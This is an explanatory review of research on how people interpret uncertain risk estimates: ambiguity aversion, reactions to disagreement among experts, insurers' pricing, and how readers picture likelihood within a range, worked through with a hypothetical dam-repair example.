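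In the earlier example, a £12 million repair would prevent a £100 million loss. At a probability of 11%, the expected loss is £11 million, so the repair is not worth paying for. An owner who acts on 12.8% expects to lose £12.8 million without the repair, so he pays for it. He switches to paying when the weight he puts on the high end of the range passes about 0.56.

An owner who does nothing because "nobody knows the probability" is behaving as though the probability were near 2%, or is applying a rule that he should act only on firm evidence, as President Bush did with the Syrian reactor. Neither is ambiguity aversion in this sense, and calling it that would suggest the wrong remedy. Narrowing the range from 2–20% to 8–14% would make an owner with *a* = 0.6 less willing to repair, because he would now act on 11.6%, but it might make an owner who requires firm evidence more willing.

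### Gains, losses and unlikely events

Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain how people insure themselves and to argue for rapid cuts in carbon emissions. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) point out that many of these applications involve losses and rare events, while most of the supporting experiments involved gains with a probability of about one half. They tested other combinations of outcome and probability on 501 people.

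Each participant first chose a colour without knowing what it was for. An opaque bag already held 100 chips in an unknown mixture of up to two colours, or up to ten. Depending on the group, participants would win or lose €20 if somebody drew a chip of their colour. They could choose a draw from this bag or from one where the probability of drawing their colour was known to be 50% (for two colours) or 10% (for ten). Everyone received €20 at the start, so nobody could leave in debt.

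Participants then compared the unknown bag with nine known probabilities, which showed the known chance they considered equivalent. An equivalent below the true average for a gain, or above it for a loss, suggests ambiguity aversion.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Median equivalent | Close to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 48% | 62.9% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 53% | 77.5% |
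| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 12% | 70.2% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 9% | 66.7% |

Only the first bet, the one most like Ellsberg's, produced clear ambiguity aversion in the group as a whole, and even then most people were close to neutral. In the published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), Kocher and colleagues conclude that people are mostly neutral or ambiguity seeking when losses or unlikely events are involved.

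The last row is the most relevant to the dam because it concerns an unlikely loss, but its results are mixed. Sixty-three per cent of participants chose the unknown bag, significantly more than half and the opposite of what ambiguity aversion predicts. But among the 25 people whose equivalents were clearly different from neutral, only 28% chose the unknown bag, and the median equivalent was 15%. The median person in this group would therefore have accepted a known 15% chance of losing €20 to avoid an unknown chance that averaged 10%.

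About four in five of the near-neutral people must therefore have chosen the unknown bag, although truly indifferent people should have split about evenly. They may have had a mild liking for ambiguity that was too weak to show up in the list of comparisons, which moved in steps of three percentage points. People with a weak preference for the unknown bag seem to have outnumbered those with a strong preference against it.

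In another version, participants had a 10% chance of losing €10 and otherwise won €10. When asked to choose directly, 58% took the unknown bag, which was not significantly more than half. But when participants gave the known chance of losing that they considered equivalent to the unknown bag, the median was 12%, which showed significant ambiguity aversion. The result therefore depended partly on how the researchers asked the question.

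People with clear preferences avoided ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. Part of the reason may be that a chance that averages 10% can turn out to be far higher but only slightly lower. Someone who dwells on how much higher it might be will find an unlikely prize more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening. Only 16 to 26 people in each group had clear preferences, though, so this pattern is less certain than the finding that most people were nearly neutral.

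A much larger study, *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), also found a difference between gains and losses. Among almost 3,000 students in 30 countries, ambiguity aversion appeared everywhere for gains but was much weaker for losses. The argument that a vague danger leads to more precaution depends on aversion to ambiguous losses, for which these games provide the weakest evidence. The losses were also small sums that the experimenters had sometimes just handed out, and losing them may not feel much like losing a home.

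### Two studies of a polluted town

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, asked about dangers closer to those in public risk assessments. They recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, with funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Participants imagined that they had to move to one of two areas, A or B, that differed only in the risk of a disease caused by pollution. Both areas were safer than where they lived.

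For Area A, participants read the results of two scientific studies, which might be 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. For Area B, they read a single known risk, which the computer adjusted until they considered the two areas equally good. Someone who averaged the two studies would consider the areas equal when Area B's risk was 175 per million. A higher figure means she would accept a greater known risk to avoid the ambiguous one.

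When the two studies' figures were close together, at 150 and 200, participants stopped at 178 on average. When the figures were 110 and 240, they stopped at 191. Both averages were above 175, the midpoint of each pair, as ambiguity aversion predicts, and the wider gap seemed to produce more aversion.

However, the study with the higher risk estimate came second in both cases. Viscusi and colleagues reversed the order for some participants and told others which study was more recent. The table shows the results for 110 and 240, and the value of *a* that each average implies.

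| Order of the studies | Told which was later | People | Average equivalent | Implied *a* | Chose exactly 240 | Chose exactly 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 191 | 0.62 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 170 | 0.46 | 1 | 4 |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 94 | 197 | 0.67 | 23 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 74 | 159 | 0.38 | 0 | 18 |

Order had a larger effect than ambiguity. With the two orders weighted equally, the average equivalent is about 181 when participants were not told which study was later and 178 when they were. Both are close to the midpoint of 175. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the first average is about 3.5, so its excess over the midpoint could be due to chance. For the narrower pair, both averages are about 178. The data therefore suggest a slight aversion to ambiguity, with equivalents perhaps 2% or 3% above the midpoint, and little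 sign that the aversion grows in proportion to the gap between the studies.

*Bayesian Decisions with Ambiguous Belief Aversion* (Viscusi and Magat, 1992) reports a statistical model of responses from 646 adults in which ambiguity aversion rose with the spread of the risk estimates, but at a decreasing rate.

Giving more weight to a later study can be sensible, since it may use better methods or describe current pollution more accurately. People may also see a trend. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, experiments on revised forecasts show that people tend to expect further change in the same direction. Neither reason applies well to participants who received no dates, although they may have assumed the second study was newer.

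Random assignment should have made the groups similar, yet the implied value of *a* ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 depending on the order of two numbers. This shows that *a* is not a fixed trait. If the same weights applied to a dam with estimates of 2% and 20%, readers would act on a risk of about 8.8% when the lower figure came second and 14.1% when the higher one did. The owner would reject the £12 million repair at 8.8% and pay for it at 14.1%. This is only an illustration, because the risks in the survey were hundreds of times smaller.

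Participants also differed in a way the averages don't show. The median answer was never more than 10 cases per million from the midpoint, so most people roughly averaged the studies. But 13 of the 58 people in the first row chose 240, as if the more alarming study were the only one. Without them, the group's average would have been 177. An official who publishes such a range could expect most readers to react mildly and a sizeable minority to adopt the worst figure.

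Viscusi and colleagues also tested ranges with a central estimate, using the risk of fatal lymph cancer. Participants read that several studies gave an average of 130 cases per million, with a range of either 125 to 155 or 105 to 135. The median participant used the stated average in both cases. The mean equivalent was also 130 for the lower range, but it was significantly higher for the upper range, which extended further above the average than below it. They conclude that fear of the worst case explains much of the aversion, more than the spread itself does. The dam estimate, "10% (between 2% and 30%)", also has a range that extends further above the central figure than below it.

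These participants had to choose between two dangers, so they could not ignore the ambiguous one. They also read about studies that disagreed, and people may react differently to a range from a single source.

An ambiguous danger can be preferable when people will learn more and can change course. Suppose a family must choose between a town with a known 11% risk and one where the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. If they will soon learn the true risk and can move cheaply, they should choose the second town. They will stay if the risk is 2% and move to the first town if it is 20%, so the risk they face from then on averages 6.5%. Viscusi and colleagues make the same point with slot machines, where a player can try the unfamiliar machine and leave if it pays badly.

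In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) found similar caution about drinking water. Households gave too much weight to uncertain threats from traces of prescription drugs, the weed killer atrazine and BPA, a chemical in plastic bottles. The economists warn that regulators who follow these reactions may spend money on vague threats when it would do more good elsewhere. Their warning assumes that precaution should be based on expected harm, a standard that defenders of ambiguity aversion dispute.

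### Worry about a cancer risk

In *Laypersons' Responses to the Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Cancer Risk Estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2009), 48 American adults in eight focus groups discussed estimates of a person's risk of colon cancer. Most found "somewhere between 5% and 13%" more worrying than "9%", but some found it less worrying and others saw no difference.

Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, followed this with two web experiments on adults aged 40 and over. In the first, 240 people saw a risk estimate as either a single figure or a range with no central estimate, presented either in words or on a bar graph running from 0% to 100%. The range increased both worry and perceived risk when it was given in words, as expected from ambiguity aversion, but reduced both when it was shown on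 the graph.

The graph's long scale may have made 13% look small, but it would have done the same for 9%, so it can't fully explain why the range was less worrying than the single figure. Van der Bles and colleagues report that the second experiment, which compared a range in words with a range in both words and a graph, found no significant difference in worry or perceived risk. The graph's calming effect may therefore disappear when the numbers also appear in the text, or it may have been a chance result.

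Under the weighted-range model, perceived risk should change only slightly. The midpoint of the range is 9%, so a reader with *a* = 0.6 would act on 9.8%. Worry can rise by more than that because it isn't an estimate of probability. Someone may dislike that doctors don't know her risk, even if her best guess is still 9%. The range worried people low in optimism more than it worried optimists, which suggests that *a*, or something like it, also varies with personality.

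Han and colleagues also told people how their risk compared with that of others, and found that this comparison affected perceived risk less when the estimate was uncertain. A resident who reads that her dam is twice as risky as the average may give the comparison less weight if both figures come with wide ranges.

In Johnson and Slovic's chemical hazard experiments, respondents were more likely to worry when the lower limit of a range was zero than when it was one in ten million. This contradicts the model, under which lowering the bottom of a range should make people act on a lower figure. On average, respondents agreed that a limit of zero meant that the government could be wrong and the true risk was higher. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the effect as small. It suggests that readers judge whether a limit is believable before they weigh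 it, so an implausibly low limit can fail to reassure them.

The cancer experiments measured worry and perceived risk, but not whether people had a screening test or changed their diet. They show that a range stated in words can make a danger feel more serious, which is only one step towards taking precautions.

### When the precaution is ambiguous

People also need to believe that a precaution will work before they pay for it. Suppose the engineers know that the dam has an 18% chance of failing, but can say only that the repair would remove 50% to 90% of that risk. The repair still costs £12 million, and a failure would still cost £100 million.

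At the midpoint, the repair removes 70% of the risk, which reduces the expected loss by £12.6 million, so a neutral owner pays for it. For the repair the worse end of the range is the low one. An averse owner who gives that end a weight of 0.6 acts on

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66%.

He knows this dam's risk and expects the repair to save £11.9 million, just less than it costs, so he leaves the dam alone. The same attitude led him to repair a dam whose risk was uncertain.

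Ambiguity-averse people favour the option with the less ambiguous outcome, which isn't always the precaution. A repair that is certain to halve a risk of 2% to 20% narrows the range to 1% to 10%. A neutral owner values this as a reduction of 5.5 percentage points, and an owner with *a* = 0.6 values it as a reduction of 6.4 points. The averse owner values the repair more because it also removes some of the ambiguity. An untested repair that might weaken the dam would add ambiguity and could deter him.

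Survey evidence suggests that people respond to both kinds of ambiguity. In *Perceived Ambiguity About Cancer Prevention Recommendations*, Han, Moser and Klein (2006) analysed a 2003 national survey of Americans. People who considered the recommendations more ambiguous thought they had a higher risk of cancer and worried about it more, but were also less likely to think that cancer could be prevented. Worry and a higher perceived risk give people a reason to act, while doubt about prevention gives them a reason not to. The survey can't show which came first, since people who already felt that cancer was unavoidable may have paid less attention to the advice and found it less clear.

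Ambiguity aversion may also partly explain why weak evidence for eye protection made people less willing to wear it in one of Schneider and colleagues' trials. Kocher and colleagues cite theoretical work that uses ambiguity aversion to explain why few people take genetic tests, even free ones.

Engineers can influence an owner's decision about a repair by choosing which uncertainties to report. An ambiguity-averse owner is more likely to pay for the repair if the report gives a range for the danger and a single figure for the repair's benefit than if it does the reverse, even when the best estimates are the same. Reporting both as ranges avoids this bias but makes the owner's calculation harder.

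## Whether a range is read as disagreement among experts

Participants in the polluted-town survey knew why the risk was uncertain, because they had read two studies with different results. Readers of a published range often don't know the reason. When an agency says that a dam's chance of failing is between 2% and 20%, its engineers may have disagreed, or a single engineer may have been unsure. People who assume the engineers disagreed may think less of them, or believe whichever side they prefer.

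### Three ways to get the same range

Any of these situations could lie behind the agency's "between 2% and 20%".

| Origin | The engineers' views | What the range leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's uncertainty | One engineer's best estimate is 11%, but she thinks the right figure could be as low as 2% or as high as 20% | Whether other engineers agree with her |
| Scattered estimates | Ten engineers say 2%, 6%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 11%, 13%, 15%, 16% and 20% | How unsure each engineer is |
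| Two camps | Five engineers say 2% and five say 20% | That nobody believes the figures in between |

The single engineer's best estimate is 11%, and each group of ten also averages 11%. If a failure would cost £100 million and a repair £12 million, an owner who must decide today should not repair the dam in any of the three cases.

The source of the range matters once the owner can find out more. Suppose one camp believes there is soft clay under the dam and the other does not. If the two are equally likely to be right, a borehole that settled the question would be worth up to £4 million, by the same arithmetic as the earlier survey. Now suppose a study could show which of the ten scattered, equally likely estimates was right. The owner would repair the dam if that estimate was 13% or more and otherwise accept the risk. That would cost £9.4 million on average instead of £11 million, so the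 study would be worth only £1.6 million.

The single engineer's limits describe her own doubt, while the ten engineers' limits show only how far apart their best guesses are. Any of the ten might think the right figure could be 40%. If they all relied on the same faulty drawings, they could agree closely and all be wrong. A range from the lowest answer to the highest also tends to widen, and can never narrow, as an agency asks more engineers, although the agency learns something from each of them.

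A range can reflect differences between models without any dispute among scientists. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, Benjamin and Budescu (2018) attribute disagreement among climate projections to models that differ in structure, parameters and initial conditions. One scientist could run several such models and report the lowest and highest results.

### How people explain a range

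In October 1993, Johnson and Slovic held two focus groups in Eugene, Oregon, with 13 people in all. Participants read a mock news story about a chemical from an abandoned waste site. The story gave the most likely added risk of cancer as one in a thousand, with a range from zero to one in a hundred.

Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, record a variety of explanations. Some participants thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was being unusually honest, while several thought it had no idea what the risk was. Others suspected politics. One speculated that officials would play up the danger if they had the money to clean up the site and wanted credit for it, and play it down if they didn't.

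Only a few remarks came close to treating the range as a disagreement. One participant thought that the reporter or somebody else might be using the range to criticise the EPA's figure, because the story did not say that the agency had produced both. Another asked what the "other research" was and where it came from. A third said that without an explanation she had decided the agency was incompetent, perhaps because "their studies keep giving them different information". Stating who produced the range would easily prevent the first misreading.

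Johnson later put the question to more people. In 2000 he mailed a survey to households within a mile of factories in central New Jersey, and 213 people replied. They read that industry experts put an added cancer risk at one in a million, but thought that it could be as low as one in ten million or as high as one in a hundred thousand. Johnson and Slovic (2003), in *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*, report these explanations for why the experts had given a range:

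| Explanation | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The experts did not know the risk | 44% |
| The industry was being deceptive, usually to make the risk seem lower | 32% |
| Problems with data or analysis | 15% |
| The experts were protecting themselves from blame | 9% |

Disagreement among the experts does not appear in this list. Some residents may have mentioned it and been counted under data problems, but it cannot have been a common answer. The text gave them little reason to think of it, since it attributed the whole range to "the industry experts" as a group. They might also have been less suspicious of another source, since most said they would rather hear such estimates from the government than from industry.

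Johnson and Slovic also report that most of the people they interviewed did not know that risk estimates were uncertain. Ignorance or dishonesty would be an obvious explanation for a range to someone who expects science to supply one correct number. Others may not notice the range. In two of the Oregon experiments, 20% and 17% of those who had read a range said the story contained a single number.

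This very small body of evidence consists of a few dozen interviews and open questionnaires, plus one survey question about one factory, all American and at least twenty years old. None of it includes a rating of how much the experts seemed to disagree. Participants in the large British and international trust experiments rated how uncertain a number seemed, not how much experts disagreed about it. The closest later evidence comes from experiments on sea-level forecasts, which suggest that people can infer agreement or dispute from likelihood wording that mentions neither. Nobody knows how often people do this when they see a numerical range.

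### What people think when experts disagree

If readers did take a range as a sign that experts disagree, they would probably suspect the experts' motives. The New Jersey survey separately asked why experts often disagree about industrial risks, and offered several reasons to choose from. 3% of people chose incompetence alone and 14% chose limited scientific knowledge alone. About 77% chose an answer that included the interests of the experts' employers. Most of that group chose an option that combined all the reasons, which may have been an easy way to avoid deciding between them.

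A dispute can also change which figure people believe. Johnson and Slovic told people in Oregon that most scientists thought a risk was low but a few thought it was higher, though still low in absolute terms. Most participants assumed the worst and doubted the majority. The same response would lead to a large error in the dam example. If eighteen engineers estimate 2% and two estimate 20%, the average is 3.8%, but someone who sides with the minority acts on a figure about five times as high.

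The psychologist Michael Smithson directly compared disagreement, where two equally believable sources give different messages, with shared uncertainty, where both give the same vague message containing equivalent information. For the dam, this would mean comparing two engineers who say 2% and 20% with two who both say "between 2% and 20%". In the three studies in *Conflict Aversion* (1999), people generally preferred the agreed but vague messages and thought conflicting sources less credible.

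Smithson proposes two explanations. Conflict may make people suspect that the sources are incompetent or dishonest. It also forces people to disagree with somebody. A resident who hears the same range from both engineers can believe both, though she is left uncertain. If one says 2% and the other says 20%, she can't accept both figures, and if she settles on 11% she disagrees with both engineers.

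The preference for agreement was marked when the outcome was good, but people divided almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer the conflicting sources, possibly because a dissenting expert offers some hope. Most public risk estimates concern bad outcomes, so Smithson's results give little reason to expect people to avoid a risk more because experts dispute its size. The loss of credibility is a greater concern, because it did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad.

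People may also see conflict where experts would see none. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, a later study of 395 adults, Smithson found that participants perceived conflict even between two ranges with the same midpoint when one lay inside the other. If one engineer says "between 8% and 14%" and another says "between 2% and 20%", both ranges centre on 11% and the engineers may differ only in how cautious they are. Two agencies that published such ranges could still appear to disagree.

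### What insurers charge when their advisers disagree

Smithson's distinction matters commercially to insurers, who buy risk estimates from specialist firms and use them to set prices. For *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) surveyed 80 people who worked for US insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries.

Participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane. Severe damage to a home would lead to a $100,000 claim, and two modelling firms had estimated the yearly chance of such damage. The firms either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or gave conflicting estimates of 0.5% and 2%. Each participant priced three of the nine combinations of hazard and estimate. The table shows the geometric mean of the lowest yearly premiums they would charge, before administrative costs. A geometric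 mean limits the influence of a few very high answers.

| Hazard | Firms agree on 1% | Firms agree on 0.5% to 2% | One firm says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Premiums were 25% higher for the agreed range and 30% higher for the conflicting estimates than for the agreed 1%. Both increases were statistically significant, and Cabantous and colleagues attribute them to ambiguity aversion.

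Much of the increase may come from simple averaging, though. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, not 1%, so an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity should expect to pay out $1,250 per home instead of $1,000. That would justify a 25% higher premium, which is the entire increase for the agreed range.

Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they used $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correct figure, insurers' premiums exceeded the expected loss by an average of $632 when the risk was known, $857 for the agreed range and $823 for the conflicting estimates. By this measure, insurers still show some ambiguity aversion, but conflict does not increase it.

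Cabantous and colleagues predicted that insurers would charge more when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range. Across all three hazards, the difference was only 4.5% and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.45). When the firms disagreed, premiums were 8.5% higher for floods and 13.9% higher for hurricanes, but neither difference was significant. Premiums for fire were 8.3% lower, a difference that just reached significance. The 25 to 29 answers in each cell were too few to measure such differences precisely.

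The median premium was $1,500 for the agreed range and $1,925 for the conflicting estimates, which hints at a stronger reaction to conflict. The higher premium is close to the $2,000 an insurer would expect to pay out if the more pessimistic firm were right, so some insurers may have dealt with the dispute by adopting the higher estimate.

Participants also judged the modelling firms. For fire, everyone considered the firms competent when they agreed on 1%, but only 79% did when they agreed on a range and 60% when they disagreed. The share who thought at least one firm had done its work badly was 15% when the firms agreed on 1%, 17% when they agreed on a range and 44% when they disagreed. Yet these insurers charged less for the fire risk when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range. Perhaps the insurers knew how often houses burn and decided the firm with the higher figure was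 wrong.

The pattern was different for hurricanes. When the firms agreed on 1%, 66% of insurers thought them competent, compared with 80% when the firms agreed on a range and 69% when they disagreed. About half the insurers found something unusual in the agreed 1%, compared with a third for the agreed range. These differences were not significant, but they make sense for a hazard with few past cases. Insurers have long records of house fires and can expect competent firms to agree, but they may distrust anyone who claims to know the exact chance of a hurricane.

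The scenarios' wording may have affected these judgements. The conflict scenario described a "strong disagreement" between two confident firms, while in the agreed-range scenario both firms admitted that a precise estimate was difficult. Insurers may therefore have been reacting to overconfidence as well as to conflict. The questionnaire also asked how far the two firms seemed to agree. The answers would have shown whether insurers still saw an explicitly shared range as a dispute, but the paper does not report them.

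### How much harm disagreement does

The two reviews of science communication appear to differ in their findings. Among the publications Gustafson and Rice examined, 17 reported that telling people about disagreement among experts or in the evidence had a harmful effect, and none reported a beneficial one. Guo and colleagues found that disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable on average (*d* = −0.12) but had no significant effect on credibility.

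Both can be right, since an effect can nearly always point the same way and still be small. Gustafson and Rice also defined harm broadly, to include believing a claim less. Someone who reads that a vaccine is safe, and then that some experts doubt it, has reason to be less sure, because those experts may have evidence against the claim. Gustafson and Rice offer this as one explanation for their results, along with Smithson's finding that people prefer ambiguity to conflict. Loss of trust in honest experts would be harder to justify, and Guo and colleagues found no overall effect on credibility.

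The averages also hide opposite reactions. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Nan and Daily (2015) in which news of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. In another, by Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed on an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support among people who already trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not, possibly because they suspected collusion when agreement was nearly unanimous. An agency with a suspicious audience therefore can't assume that emphasizing expert agreement will help.

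Telling people that experts disagree may be no worse than giving them other reasons for uncertainty. *Navigating doubt* (2026) reports an experiment in which 946 Dutch people imagined having a severe headache that existing drugs did not relieve. They read either that a new medicine would work or that its effectiveness was uncertain, because evidence was limited, because experts disagreed, or because it depended on conditions. All three uncertain messages made people think the medicine was less effective and less willing to take it, and the reason given made no difference. None of the messages affected credibility.

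With fewer than 240 people per message, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one that Guo and colleagues report. But the result matches the earlier COVID-19 experiments, in which people trusted a fatality estimate about equally whether they read that experts disagreed or that data were lacking.

Differences in how the disagreement was presented may explain why Smithson found a loss of credibility and these experiments did not. Smithson's participants received incompatible messages from two identifiable sources, so they could conclude that at least one was wrong. The Dutch participants read only that experts disagreed, not who held which view. If this explanation is right, credibility should suffer less when readers merely suspect that a range hides a dispute than when two named experts give separate figures. Nobody seems to have tested this, and all of these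 experiments told people about the disagreement instead of letting them infer it from a range.

### Saying where a range comes from

An agency could explain its range to prevent misreading, but there is little evidence on how readers would respond. In their last Oregon experiment of that first year, with 217 people, Johnson and Slovic added to the waste-site story an explanation that the EPA had only animal tests to go on, that nobody could fully remove the uncertainty in applying them to humans, and that such uncertainty was typical of science. With this explanation, the range had no significant effect on how honest or competent the agency seemed.

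Johnson and Slovic could not tell from that result whether the explanation helped. They had also moved the story to the participants' own city and added the expected number of cancer cases, and no group read the range without the explanation.

Among people who noticed the range, those who agreed that good science typically produces ranges were less likely to think the range made the agency seem incompetent (a correlation of −0.25). This fits the idea that explaining ranges would protect an agency's reputation, but existing trust in scientists could also account for both answers. In the focus groups, one woman said a reminder that no test is ever conclusive would have helped her see the range as honest. Johnson and Slovic warn that others might see such a reminder as part of a cover-up.

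The insurer study remains the best test of how people respond to the same range when they are given different reasons for it. The reason affected opinions of the advisers, at least for fire, more clearly than it affected prices. However, no group in the study read a range without an explanation. A simple experiment could fill this gap by showing everyone "between 2% and 20%" and telling some people nothing more, some that one team was unsure, and some that two camps disagreed. Asking everyone how far the experts agreed would show what people assume when a range is not explained.

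Until someone does this, the main reason to state where a range comes from is that it is useful. The dam's owner needs to know whether to pay for a borehole, ask more engineers or accept that nobody can do better. He can learn this from a single sentence, such as "this range shows one team's uncertainty" or "these are the lowest and highest of ten estimates".

### Whether to conceal a dispute

An agency whose engineers had split into two camps might prefer to write "our engineers put the risk between 2% and 20%". The wording would be defensible and would give readers less reason to suspect incompetence. If people distrust disagreeing experts more than they should, hiding the split might even give them a fairer opinion of the engineers. Gustafson and Rice advise communicators to be cautious about expressing disagreement unless it suits their context and goals, and an agency could take that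 as permission to hide the split.

But the sentence would mislead readers, who would assume that most of the engineers could accept a figure near 11%, when none of them does. The owner would not know to ask about clay, and might never pay for the borehole. He also couldn't compare the two camps' past forecasts or arguments. If the dispute came out later, people would have good reason to distrust the agency for hiding it.

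The British dossier on Iraq's weapons understated the intelligence committee's doubts. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the official inquiry found no deliberate distortion but noted that the government wanted a document to support its policy, while the committee had aimed at a dispassionate assessment. In the United States, a Senate committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had failed to explain adequately to policymakers how uncertain their judgements on Iraq were. Both cases involved weak evidence more than disagreement among experts, but an agency that wants to appear united has a similar motive to leave out dissent.

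Exaggerating a dispute is misleading too. Gustafson and Rice cite experiments in which news reports that cast doubt on vaccine safety made people see more disagreement among scientists. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues (2015), a text that acknowledged doubt but also described the true weight of the evidence made scientists seem more certain and less divided. Saying how many experts hold each view would give readers the information they need to judge the dispute correctly, but it may not always be enough, since most people in Oregon sided with the pessimistic minority even after reading that it was small.

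An agency can reasonably leave the engineers' names and detailed arguments out of a short public notice, but it should not present their disagreement as uncertainty they all share, especially to an official who must decide what to investigate next. It could write: "Half our engineers put the risk near 2% and half near 20%, depending on whether there is clay under the dam."

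## Which part of a range people believe

A range doesn't show which of its values are most likely, even when readers know who produced it. If engineers put a dam's chance of failing between 2% and 20%, they may think 11% is much more likely than either end, or they may think all the values are equally likely. A full report would include the distribution (how likely each value is), but most published ranges omit it, so readers have to imagine their own.

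### The shapes readers imagine

*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people imagine likelihood is distributed across a range. Participants saw ranges without further information and chose among three descriptions: all values equally likely, central values more likely, or extreme values more likely. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people divided fairly evenly between the first two, and a small percentage chose the third. People who were better with numbers were more likely to favor the central values. The answers were similar for quantities such as temperature and for probabilities, so the same division probably applies to risk estimates.

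Adding a best estimate and a confidence level to a range led more people to think values near the middle were the most likely. Simple drawings of the distribution also made people's answers more alike.

Some people believe the top of a range even when they are given a best estimate. In one of Johnson and Slovic's scenarios, the most likely cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water was one in a million, but the true risk could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. Van der Bles and colleagues report that about half the respondents thought the highest number was correct. None of the three descriptions in the 2015 studies allowed for this reading, which puts all the weight at the high end.

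People can also misjudge the shape of the distribution when they have both a central figure and a confidence level. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave 200 students the average yearly rainfall of invented towns, with intervals that had a 95%, 90%, 75% or 60% chance of containing next year's total. For example, one town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance of a total within 12 inches of that. All the intervals implied nearly the same bell curve. Students then estimated the chance that the total would fall within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average.

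For 3 inches, the right answer is about 38%. Someone who thinks all values in the interval are equally likely will say 24%, because 3 inches is a quarter of 12 inches and a quarter of 95% is 24%. Students made this kind of error more often with wide, high-confidence intervals than with narrower ones. Many treated values far from the average as more likely than they were.

Students with better mathematical skills gave more accurate estimates overall, but were also more likely to spread the likelihood evenly. That seems to conflict with the 2015 finding about people who are good with numbers, though the different tasks may explain why. Choosing a description tests whether someone expects a peak. Rinne and Mazzocco's students instead had to produce probabilities in 15 to 20 seconds, and students who are good at arithmetic can quickly scale 95% down in proportion.

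### A range from 0.1% to 10%

The imagined shape matters most when one end of a range is many times the other. Suppose engineers say only that a second dam has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of failing. One careful reader takes the arithmetic midpoint:

(0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%.

Another thinks in multiples. She notices that 1% is ten times the lower limit and one tenth of the upper one, and takes the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the two limits multiplied together. With the limits in percentage points,

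√(0.1 × 10) = 1, or 1%.

The two readers' estimates differ fivefold, though neither reader made an arithmetic error. For a range of 8% to 14%, the same two methods give 11% and 10.6%, so the choice of method hardly matters. For a range of 2% to 20%, they give 11% and 6.3%.

Howard showed that a single decision should be based on the mean of the possible values, which is not necessarily the midpoint of the range. The table shows that mean for several ways of reading the range, and the expected loss if a failure would cost £100 million.

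| How the reader spreads the likelihood | Chance the right figure is below 1% | Mean | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across percentage points | 9% | 5.05% | £5.05 million |
| Evenly across multiples, so that 0.1–1% is as likely as 1–10% | 50% | 2.15% | £2.15 million |
| Half at each end | 50% | 5.05% | £5.05 million |
| All at the top | 0% | 10% | £10 million |
| All at the bottom | 100% | 0.1% | £0.1 million |

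The reader who thinks in multiples should therefore act on about 2%, even though she thinks the right figure is as likely to be below 1% as above it. The high values are more spread out, but they raise the mean a great deal. This narrows the gap between the two careful readers from fivefold to a little over twofold, which can still change a decision. If the repair cost £3 million, only the reader with the higher estimate would pay for it.

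The three descriptions in the 2015 studies would not fully distinguish between these readers, because someone who says that central values are likelier might be thinking of 5% or 1%. Writing "1% (between 0.1% and 10%)" would show readers which centre the engineers meant, and adding that the mean is about 2% would give the owner the figure he needs.

### Politics and the likely value

Readers left to choose a value from a range may choose one that suits them. In two studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought were likely, on topics such as climate change and gun laws. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for skill with numbers and for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It shrank when they made the correct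 interpretation clear, and in one case a graph appeared to eliminate it.

Asking people whether they trust a range could easily fail to reveal that they believe different parts of it. Suppose one resident opposes spending on dams and takes "between 0.1% and 10%" to mean about 0.1%, while a neighbour who wants the repair takes it to mean about 10%. Both can truthfully say they trust the engineers' range, yet their figures differ a hundredfold. If the engineers had reported only "1%", both residents would have had to disagree with them to keep their figures.

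Dieckmann and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but some of it could be sensible. A resident who has good independent evidence that the dam is sound should think the low values are more likely, but she would be wrong to attribute that view to the engineers. Clarifying how to interpret the range helped, which suggests that many people were filling a gap in the information and were willing to use the right distribution when they had it.

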